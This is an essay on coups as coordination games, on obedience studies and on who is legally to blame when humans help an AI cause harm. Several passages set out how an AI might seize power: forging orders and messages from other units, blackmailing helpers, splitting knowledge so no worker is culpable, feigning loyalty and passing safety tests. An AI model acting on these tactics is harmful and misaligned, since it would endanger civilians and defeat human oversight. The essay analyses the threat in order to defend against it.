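Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where people want to do whatever others are doing and so act on their beliefs about what others will do. Singh argues against the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political opinions had little influence on which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

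Suppose, for example, that an officer gains 1 point by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 4 by joining one that fails. An officer who stands aside loses 1 point if the coup succeeds, because the new rulers will hold it against them, and nothing if it fails. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, and the expected value of standing aside is −*p*. Joining is better when *p* is more than two-thirds.

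The officer's opinion of the coup does not affect this calculation. A coup that everyone privately opposes will still succeed if they all think it has an 80 per cent chance, because they will all join. If they think the chance is only 50 per cent, they will all stand aside and the coup will fail, even if everyone privately supports it.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. Davidson describes another tactic on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, in which plotters gather the country's senior officers, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. With tactics like these, a tenth of an army can defeat the other nine-tenths, as long as those nine-tenths don't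 know how many of them oppose the coup.

Orbach, a historian of coups, finds the theory useful but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and his statistics start in 1950, which leaves out the coups Orbach knows best. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. The plotters kept telling other officers that the whole army was with them, but few believed them after the radio announced that Hitler had survived.

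The example can include conscience and ideology as a deduction from the payoff for joining. If guilt takes 2 points off an officer's payoff, the necessary probability of success rises from two-thirds to 1, so the officer will not join even a coup that is certain to succeed. Singh's account describes people who could accept either outcome, but an army also contains some who could not, and a plotter has to work around them.

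An AI that openly called on soldiers to follow it would struggle with both groups. Few soldiers would expect their comrades to obey an AI, so few would obey it themselves. Its chances would be much better if it hid behind a human officer, because soldiers would then be guessing how many others supported that officer. It could also be very good at making success look inevitable by faking messages from other units. Davidson and colleagues imagine a coup in which plotters hack the AI adviser used by most of a country's military personnel, so that it tells them all at the same time that the army supports the coup.

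Controlling information might be harder than it sounds. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that nobody can monopolise information in a modern country. But a good enough forger might not need a monopoly if soldiers could no longer tell which messages were real.

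### Beijing in 1989 and Moscow in 1991

In May 1989, as huge crowds demonstrated for democracy in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, based nearby. At a meeting on 18 May, his superiors ordered him to send 15,000 troops, with live ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, into the city by 20 May to enforce martial law.

Xu refused to lead them. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript of his court-martial, in which he recalled telling his superiors that politicians should resolve the protests, and that the police would be enough if force was necessary. He said that in a battle it was clear who the enemy was, but in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together". He also warned that whoever carried out the order might go down as a "sinner of history".

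But Xu did not try to stop anyone else. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar. He told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order, and that only he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion. The 38th Group Army entered Beijing under other officers, and the soldiers sent to clear the city killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Xu received five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*.

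Xu was a very senior accomplice to lose, yet he was quickly replaced. His refusal could have mattered more if other commanders had known about it early enough to join him. The prosecutors seem to have understood this, since they complained at length about foreign news reports of the refusal and about leaflets in Tiananmen Square that called Xu a hero of democracy. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that the trial was secret and that the public first saw it when a six-hour video appeared online in November 2025.

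In Moscow two years later, doubts spread among many officers at once. On 19 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, announced that they had taken over from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into the city, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from its parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.

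In The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), the journalist Alexander Golts credits much of the coup's defeat to officers who refused orders. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, said he refused to arrest Yeltsin on the first evening, although he risked a military tribunal if the coup succeeded. The commander of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, also agreed not to arrest Yeltsin. According to Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021), Alpha's members told their commander that they would not storm the White House.

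These men had reasons other than conscience. Golts thinks Grachev mainly wanted to be on the winning side. Grachev sent a battalion to the White House, let the plotters think it had taken control of the building, and told Yeltsin it was there to protect him. The officers also expected to take the blame for any bloodshed. One recalled that since 1988 he had received orders to use troops against civilians only by telephone, and the plotters also refused to put their orders in writing. Alpha had taken part in an attack in Vilnius that January in which 14 Lithuanians and one of its own men died. The KGB hid the unit's involvement, and no senior official went to the man's funeral.

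Other evidence suggests less open refusal than Golts describes. The tanks entered Moscow as ordered. Grachev had helped to plan the state of emergency before the coup, and nobody objected at a meeting on 20 August to prepare the attack on the White House. Grachev testified that he thought the attack was dubious but kept his opinion to himself. Large crowds had also gathered around the building, so an assault would have meant a massacre, and the plotters called it off.

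Singh's explanation fits both versions. As Orbach summarises it, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they did not give the final order. Soldiers might not have the same worries about blame if an AI forged written orders from a lawful commander, because they would have the paperwork that the plotters in Moscow would not give them.

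### How often people obey

The best-known evidence on how ordinary people respond to a harmful order comes from a laboratory at Yale. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, told 40 men that they were helping with research on learning and memory. Each man was to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a participant wanted to stop, an experimenter told him to continue.

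Of the 40 participants, 26 went up to 450 volts. According to The Open University, the professionals Milgram had asked for predictions thought nobody would.

People usually quote this 65 per cent figure, but Scientific American points out that Milgram's 1974 book describes 18 versions of the experiment, with widely varying results.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
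| Someone else works the switches while the participant helps | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About a fifth |
| Two other "participants", really actors, refuse first | 4 of 40 |

The figure of 37 out of 40 was the highest in the project, according to the Dublin Review of Books. It weakens the hope that people will refuse to help an AI, because most of the AI's helpers would do one small part of the job while somebody else launched the drones. The telephone version is more encouraging, since an AI would usually have to give its orders from a distance. Some participants in that version secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported. An AI with cameras could detect this, although a camera may not intimidate people as much as a scientist standing behind them. The version with two refusals suggests that people who won't refuse alone will often refuse if others do too, much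 as Singh's account predicts.

Psychologists have criticised the ethics and methods of the experiments since 1964, with renewed debate since about 2000, according to *The Obedience Experiments*. Archived recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script and pressed people harder than the published account suggests. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real, and those who believed in them were more likely to stop, so the 65 per cent figure is probably too high. In a 2009 study, however, the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment up to 150 volts, and 70 per cent of people were ready to go on, compared with about 82 per cent of Milgram's participants at the same point.

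In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied real killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 Germans. Many were middle-aged men from Hamburg, and few were committed Nazis. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in Poland. Visibly upset, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others found ways to avoid shooting or asked to stop after it began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men assigned to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

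Browning relied mainly on records of interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had strong reasons to minimise their own part. He put most weight on conformity, because stepping out meant leaving the killing to comrades and looking weak. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, argued that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. If Goldhagen is right, an AI would find it harder to get help, because it would need people who already wanted its victims dead. On Browning's account, it might get help from almost any close-knit group.

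The other men carried on shooting, so neither historian found that the refusals saved many lives. If 65 per cent of people obey, an AI that needs 50 helpers has to ask roughly 77 people. The 27 who refuse make a difference only if one of them tells somebody who can stop the project. Xu and most of the policemen who avoided shooting only stepped aside. They had nobody to report the order to because they were resisting their own government, whereas someone who refused to help an AI could call the police.

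### Where the comparison breaks down

In July 1944 German officers thought that killing Hitler would free the army to turn against the regime. Destroying one copy of an AI may achieve nothing if others are running elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a single AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system that matched the human brain in efficiency. Copies of the same model may also have the same goals, so an AI's lieutenants would be much less likely than Grachev to change sides.

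Davidson and colleagues also think that such systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. In Moscow, the plotters hesitated for two days while Yeltsin's supporters gathered. An AI could have new orders ready within seconds of a setback, although its soldiers would still need time to reach the White House.

Fear of arrest and punishment also restrains commanders. Grachev had to consider what a tribunal would do to him, and most people who plan coups know they may be shot if they lose. It is unclear whether anything frightens an AI in this way. It may not mind being deleted, or it may expect another copy to carry out its plan.

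In other respects, an AI is easier to stop than a general. If all its copies run in one company's data centres, a few engineers can shut it down in minutes without having to persuade any soldiers. They can also study copies of it in advance and test how it responds to an opportunity to seize power, which nobody can do with a general. These advantages last only while people control the computers and the AI does not know how to pass the tests.

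All of these differences concern the commander. The soldiers may also change, because an AI could command machines that do not refuse.

### Loyal machines

Davidson and colleagues argue that if robots and drones could fully replace soldiers, whoever controlled them could seize power without persuading anyone to support them. Today a coup requires the cooperation of human soldiers. Established democracies seldom have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

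A leader could gain that control in four ways. The army might design its machines to obey one person, such as the head of state. An AI company's chief executive might build a secret loyalty into the company's AI, which each generation would pass on to the next. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might take over the army's machines. Or a company with automated factories might build its own army before the government noticed.

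The leader would not need all the machines. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if the AI systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that 10 per cent of them could be enough if the other 90 per cent were programmed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In Singh's terms, the loyal machines would act regardless of who was likely to win, and the neutral ones would never join the other side.

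Human soldiers also belong to the society they live in. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because it had become so unpopular. Rulers with enough capable AI could replace the officials and workers who turned against them, and even the allies who had helped them take over.

An obvious reply is that engineers could build machines that refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend this themselves. They want military AI to obey the law and reject illegal orders, and they suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Their other proposals would make sure that no individual controlled enough machines for a coup:

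- Different officers would each command a small group of machines, or large groups would act only on orders that several people had approved.
- Armies would buy from several suppliers, whose designs would come from different AI companies.
- Each machine would have an off switch that did not depend on its AI working properly.

Milgram's and Browning's work suggests that human refusal is not a very reliable safeguard. A drone that always refused to fire on unarmed civilians would have been a better safeguard at Józefów than the 500 policemen were. But Davidson and colleagues point out that today's military AI only follows instructions, and its operators are responsible for complying with the law. Commanders may not want machines that can overrule them, especially in a war, and a machine that decides which orders to obey could also make bad decisions.

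A leader who planned a coup might remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think the attempt would alert other powerful people, who could resist. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing.

One could also object that machines depend on people. The argument assumes robots that can do the jobs of soldiers and manual workers, and AI that outperforms the best human experts. Both are well beyond what armies have now. Until armies have them, mechanics and suppliers could refuse to keep the machines running, but a coup may be over before their refusal has any effect.

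If loyal machines do become possible, human leaders will also need fewer accomplices. A president who replaced soldiers with machines would remove the people who might have refused an AI's orders, so the commander and the AI could be dangerous together. Davidson and colleagues also consider an AI that only pretends to be loyal. Such an AI might help a leader carry out a successful coup and later take power from him, having needed only one accomplice, who thought he was in charge.

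### How far replacement has gone

No army is close to replacing its soldiers with machines, but governments are investing heavily in drones and robots. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption across the armed forces. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them as it tries to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

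The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and a four-star officer would lead it. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the team's schedule, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

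The plan keeps people in the army. Hegseth also announced new career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", who will be human, so their commander will still have to worry about whether they obey. But the command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, while Davidson and colleagues want control over military AI spread among many people. Hegseth's promise to move decisions and money closer to front-line units might partly offset this centralisation.

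The risk of a coup depends more on the number of people needed per drone than on the number of drones. At today's crew sizes, launching a thousand drones at once would take thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If one operator could supervise a hundred drones, ten willing operators could fly all thousand.

Congress has a chance to decide who may give such a force its orders, because creating a combatant command requires new legislation. Under the memo's schedule, the team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. But according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

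## When a human helper shares the blame

People can be necessary to a harm without being responsible for it. An army cannot fight without food, so the farmers who grow its wheat are as necessary to its massacres as the soldiers who shoot, but almost nobody blames the farmers. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that if an AI needed human help to arm itself, people must be responsible. That conclusion is comforting because it means there will always be somebody to hold to account.

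One explanation is that farmers supply what soldiers need to live, as everyone does, rather than what they need to fight. The philosopher Michael Walzer drew this distinction in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), though he was asking whom an enemy may attack, not whom to blame. Cécile Fabre objected in 2009 that a starving soldier can't fight. The distinction also works badly for an AI. An electrician at its data centre supplies the power it needs to run, much as a farmer supplies food, but it would be odd to excuse her for that reason if she knew the AI's drones were attacking a crowd and she could cut the power.

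Knowledge and control better explain why the farmer is innocent. A typical farmer sells wheat to a merchant, doesn't know who will eat it, and couldn't keep it from one army without keeping it from everyone. But suppose a farmer knows that a nearby unit is murdering villagers, is the only person feeding it, and keeps selling to it because it pays well. This farmer looks much more like an accomplice, even though the wheat is no more necessary than before.

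People can be to blame for help that turned out to be unnecessary. A burglar's lookout, for example, shares the blame even if nobody comes past. The same is true in international criminal law. The Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings from international courts, quotes one under which prosecutors don't have to prove that the crime would have failed without the helper. A helper can be liable even if the perpetrator doesn't know about the help. The number of people an AI needs is therefore a poor guide to how many would be to blame.

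### Two chemical suppliers

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) describes how the firm arranged sales of Zyklon B, a poison gas ordinarily used against lice. The manufacturer sent the gas directly to customers, including the SS, which used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The prosecution said deliveries to the camp had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

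The court's legal adviser told its members that they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, recorded a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid, suggested the method he used on vermin, and promised to train SS men.

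Karl Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. The prosecution had no direct evidence that he knew the gas was being used to kill people, so it relied on his position and his access to the books. His lawyer argued that killing people took so much less gas than killing insects that nobody would have noticed the difference in the orders. The court convicted both men, and the British executed them.

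The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician. The legal adviser had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence the deliveries nor prevent them. Prosecutors did not charge the bookkeeper or a stenographer, although both claimed to have read about the killings in the firm's files.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the 1980s. Other suppliers pulled out as international pressure grew, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Iraqi forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraq's own Kurds. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was 16 years and 6 months, according to the International Crimes Database's *Frans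 Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat v. The Netherlands*. But the trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove he knew Iraq would use the chemicals to commit it, the Taipei Times (2005) reported.

The excuse that somebody else would have done it also came up in both men's cases. Tesch's lawyer said the SS would have achieved its aims anyway. The presiding judge at van Anraat's trial dismissed a similar argument outright, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. If courts accepted this excuse, almost none of an AI's accomplices would be guilty, because an AI with money could usually hire someone else.

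### Knowledge or purpose

The courts disagree about how closely a helper must be connected to the crime. Customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, has the lower standard. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, a set of extracts from Yugoslavia tribunal judgments, gives that standard's two conditions for aiding and abetting: the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that the help assists the crime.

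In February 2013 the tribunal's appeal judges added a third condition. Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army, had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre. The judges acquitted him because nobody had proved that he "specifically directed" the aid towards these crimes. They said that when a helper is far from the scene, giving general assistance that also has lawful uses is not normally enough by itself to prove this.

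Opinio Juris' *Why the ICTY’s “Specifically Directed” Requirement Is Justified* (2013) defends the judges. A helper only has to know about the crimes, not intend them, so a court can't use intentions to tell criminal help from general support and has to look at what the help was directed at. Otherwise, a general who arms an ally in a mostly lawful war might become a criminal as soon as reports arrive that some of the ally's soldiers are murdering prisoners.

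Other judges thought this let powerful helpers escape responsibility. *Judging Leaders Who Facilitate* recounts that the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow the Perišić ruling and upheld a fifty-year sentence for Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had aided rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges, with one dissent, also rejected the requirement that help be specifically directed at the crimes. The dispute matters for an AI's suppliers because motors, batteries and software nearly all have lawful uses. Under the Perišić rule, a distant supplier who knew about the attacks would probably be safe. Without it, the supplier would have to argue that the parts made no substantial difference.

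The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a higher standard. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Under a literal reading, van Anraat might have escaped conviction, because the Dutch appeal court found that he acted only for profit and had no sympathy with Iraq's aims.

Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* favours the literal reading, but points out that prosecutors could instead use Article 25(3)(d), which covers someone who contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. Prosecutors could probably use this provision against an arms company's executive. They may not be able to use it against an AI's helper, because it refers to "a group of persons acting with a common purpose", and an AI and the people it has deceived would hardly count as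 such a group.

Some ICC judges have made the purpose requirement easier to meet by holding that the helper must intend to give the help but need not want the crime itself. *Rethinking SLIC* objects that this makes the word "purpose" redundant, because anyone who ships weapons intends to ship them. In July 2025 the court nevertheless followed a similar reading when it convicted Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona, who had financed and organised a militia in the Central African Republic. Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, explains that Ngaïssona's knowledge of the militia's violent anti-Muslim agenda was enough, although he did not know every detail of the crimes. The judges also set no minimum for how much help he had to give. Heinze worries that this could catch people whose help was marginal or neutral, and mentions a possible requirement that the help at least make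 the crime more likely.

An AI's attack would reach an international court only if it were part of a war or a wider campaign against civilians. Otherwise, a national court would try the helpers, and national laws differ. In the late 1950s an English judge said that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit. California requires an accomplice to murder to share the killer's purpose, according to the Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*. Someone who knowingly built an AI's drones, but only for the wages, might therefore be an accomplice to murder under English law but not under California's.

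### Suspicion and threats

Many helpers would not know the plan but would notice something odd and decide not to ask. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in 2011, in a patent dispute over a deep fryer, that wilful blindness requires more than carelessness. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and must deliberately avoid finding out.

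*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a hired worker with a "don't ask questions" attitude could be guilty on this basis. A conviction at the ICC would be harder. Zamani notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the court requires both intent and knowledge, and that recklessness, or knowingly taking a risk, is not enough. A helper who thought an attack was quite likely might not meet that standard.

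A helper's blame also depends on what they suspect. A worker on RentAHuman might guess that their employer is an AI without suspecting that it plans to kill someone. A helper who knows about the killing is no less guilty for wrongly thinking the employer is human.

Threats raise a different problem, because the helper may know exactly what they are helping to do. On 16 July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, was at a farm near Srebrenica when buses full of captured Muslim men arrived. His unit had orders to shoot them. Erdemović said that when he objected, he was told he could line up with the prisoners and die too. He estimated that he killed about 70 people.

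Erdemović pleaded guilty. In 1997, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges decided by three votes to two that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce the sentence. Erdemović eventually received five years. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, argued that the law should not require martyrdom, especially when the victims would have died whatever the soldier did.

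The Rome Statute, which states adopted the following year, is closer to Cassese's view. It can excuse even a killing if the person acts reasonably to avoid imminent death or serious injury and doesn't intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid. English law is stricter. In *Howe*, which Alldridge (1990) discusses in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, the courts refused to allow duress as a defence to murder, including for people who help a murderer.

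All these rules are about threats of death or serious injury, but an AI might more easily threaten to expose someone's secrets. A man who arms drones because an AI threatens to reveal his affair would have no defence of duress in England or at the ICC, and could only hope for a lighter sentence. Denying him the defence seems right if the drones are going to kill people, since losing a marriage or a career is a much smaller harm. But he might still deserve less blame than someone who did it for money.

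### When the planner cannot commit a crime

Accomplices are normally guilty of helping with somebody else's crime. If a person told the AI to carry out the attack, that person is the principal (the main offender), and the usual rules apply. But if the AI made the plan itself, there may legally be no murder for a human helper to be an accomplice to, because the law doesn't treat an AI as a person or recognise it as having a guilty mind.

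It is also hard to convict a company. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that a company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute a human being's actions and state of mind to it. If an AI runs the company and none of the humans know what the AI is doing, the court has no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

Van Anraat made a seemingly similar argument that Dutch courts could not try him as an accomplice of Saddam Hussein and other Iraqi leaders because those leaders were immune from trial in the Netherlands. He lost, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, as JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010) reported. The case doesn't settle what happens when no human principal exists, because human beings had undoubtedly ordered those gas attacks and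 the only question was which courts could judge them.

Older English cases come closer. Alldridge distinguishes two theories of helping. On the narrow theory, which English courts held in the eighteenth century, a helper can be guilty only if there is a perpetrator who could be convicted. On the broad theory, a helper can be guilty as long as somebody did what the law forbids, even if that person has an excuse.

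Courts that held the narrow theory needed a way to convict people who used others to commit crimes. In 1575, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. Later lawyers described his wife as an "innocent agent", almost an instrument. This doctrine lets courts convict a planner who used an innocent helper. When the planner is an AI, however, the human helper may be guilty, while the AI may be incapable of guilt.

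A case from 1838 fits better. An insane man gathered a mob and killed a constable while leading it. His followers knew what he intended and helped him, and the court convicted them as principals. An AI's knowing accomplices resemble those followers, though Alldridge attributes the convictions to a very wide idea of perpetration that was current at the time. The leader was also human, so the law certainly regarded him as able to kill someone. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project proposes a status for AI agents between persons and things, in which they could behave criminally but, like children, could not be punished. If courts accepted that status, the broad theory would cover an AI's helpers too.

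Otherwise, prosecutors could treat the helper as the direct perpetrator and the AI as a tool, like a timer on a bomb. That argument is easy to make against someone who launches an armed drone at a crowd. Against someone who only assembled the drone, prosecutors would have to show that the AI's later decision didn't break the chain of causation. A free and informed choice by another adult usually breaks it. In 2007 Britain's highest court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for somebody else, because the victim chose to inject it.

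The law does not respect an AI's choices as it does an adult's, so a court might decide that the AI's choice does not break the chain of causation. The assembler would then be in a worse position, because with no human principal to assist, she would be the killer rather than an accomplice. *AI and the Law* notes that defendants might call an AI's unpredicted output an intervening cause, but that would not help somebody who knew the plan. She would do better to argue that she lacked control. Paola Gaeta, whose proposal Zamani summarises, thinks a person can commit a crime through an autonomous weapon if they have sufficient control over the circumstances and foresee the likely result. An assembler has little control once the drones leave the workshop.

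The other solution is to charge an offence that doesn't require a principal offender. England's Explosive Substances Act 1883 punishes people who make or hold explosive devices in suspicious circumstances, unless they can show a lawful purpose, so the court would not have to decide anything about the AI. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also punishes helping with a crime the helper expects, whether or not that crime happens. It lets a court ask whether the helper would have had a guilty mind if they had done the act themselves. It is less clear whether an AI's attack could count as the expected crime.

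*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* examines new offences of endangering people through AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further and proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for workers who run commonly known risks by taking jobs from AI agents. This could repeat the mistake about the farmer by punishing people because they were involved. The danger would be greater when nobody can trace the AI's user because, according to the paper, the worker may then be the only person the police can find, and the police would have a strong incentive to hold somebody responsible.

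The paper considers four possible defendants in each of five scenarios and finds only one clear case of liability among the twenty combinations, that of a user who sets out to commit a crime. This count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is, because the defendant in five of the twenty is the AI itself. In every scenario, the hired worker's liability depends on what they knew.

### One assembler, four versions

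Imagine that an AI runs a company in England and has its own reasons for attacking a crowd. The company orders drones, and one employee assembles them and fits each with an explosive charge. Another employee launches them, killing several people.

| The assembler's situation | Moral answer | Likely legal answer in England |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the plan | Fully to blame | Murder, if the court gets round the missing principal; otherwise a serious explosives offence |
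| She suspects it and avoids asking | Largely to blame | Explosives offence; murder only if her suspicion amounts to knowledge and intent |
| The AI deceives her: she thinks the charges are for destroying old landmines | Not to blame, unless the story was obviously false | Probably no crime |
| She knows, but the AI has hired someone who threatens to kill her son | Little or no blame, if she had no safe way to warn anyone | No defence to murder, but possibly a defence to the explosives offence |

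The assembler who suspects but doesn't know is the hardest to judge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an older rule under which a person could be guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they foresaw that the accomplice might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent. Morally, a lot depends on how easily she could have checked. If she could have rung the mine-clearance charity named on the order and chose not to, she is nearly as bad as someone who knew.

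The law differs most from popular moral judgment when the assembler is under threat. A jury might sympathise with a mother who armed the drones to save her son, but an English judge would have to tell the jurors that duress is no defence to murder. Prosecutors could avoid this conflict by charging her only with the explosives offence. If the threat ended before the launch and she still told nobody, her moral excuse would be weaker.

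The employee who launches the drones could be in any of the same four situations, and his may differ from hers. If he knows the plan and she doesn't, only he is guilty, even though the attack needed both of them.

### Many hands

The assembler does a large and obvious part of the work, but most of the people who help produce a thousand drones do far less, and each can say their part was too small to matter. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a version of this "the problem of many hands." He was writing about government decisions to which so many officials contribute that nobody seems responsible for the result.

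Making only a small contribution is a poor excuse by itself. Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who come to a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry, yet no single bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager. The bandits all still did wrong, because they knew what they were doing together. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz similarly argued that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, however little difference their own part makes.

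Blame also shouldn't be divided by the amount of work. Suppose a thousand small drones take 100,000 hours of labour in all. If blame were proportional to hours, someone who knowingly spent four hours fitting the charges would carry one part in 25,000 of it. Courts don't divide guilt this way, although they may give minor helpers shorter sentences. Customary law requires the help to have a substantial effect, which could still protect someone whose help was trivial.

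Blame is harder to assign when a task is split among many people and none of them knows enough about the whole. One worker may know that the charges are live, another that the customer is not an army, and a third that the delivery address overlooks a stadium. Even if they know almost everything between them, a court trying one of them for murder will normally consider only what that person knew. Knowledge gets divided this way by accident in large organisations, but an AI could do it on purpose by deciding what to tell each worker. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a terrorist plot divided into five lawful errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets to a match, so that none of the five workers would know enough to be guilty.

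The paper suggests that courts may come to expect people who work for AI agents to take reasonable care, which would include questioning suspicious orders. The Dutch appeal court similarly warned in van Anraat's case that people who trade in weapons or their raw materials risk prosecution if they are not vigilant. Such a duty makes more sense for a seller of explosives, who can check the customer, than for a driver carrying sealed crates. But a seller who asked all the right questions and received convincing lies would have done nothing wrong, and anyone looking for a person to blame would then have to ask who put the AI in charge of the company.

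## Commanders, operators and states

When an army uses a weapon, it is usually easy to find out who chose it. Officials paid for it, lawyers and generals approved it, a commander decided to use it and an operator switched it on. Most governments hold that one of these people, or the state they work for, is always responsible for what the weapon does. Some philosophers think that if a machine learns from experience and picks its own targets, all of these people may have a valid excuse for what it does.

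Suppose an army puts a capable AI in charge of a thousand drones, and a commander orders it to stop an enemy unit from crossing a river. The enemy soldiers drop their rifles and raise their hands, and the drones kill them anyway. If a soldier did this deliberately, it would be a war crime. But the commander never ordered the killings, the operator had no time to stop them, and the engineers never saw the AI do anything like this in tests.

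### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that the operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does if it works as the manufacturer described, and that the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Both rules assume that somebody can predict and control the machine's behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory undermines this assumption, because its behaviour comes to depend on experiences that nobody chose for it. Matthias's examples were peaceful, such as a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building. He thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, and that society would therefore have to accept cases in which nobody was responsible.

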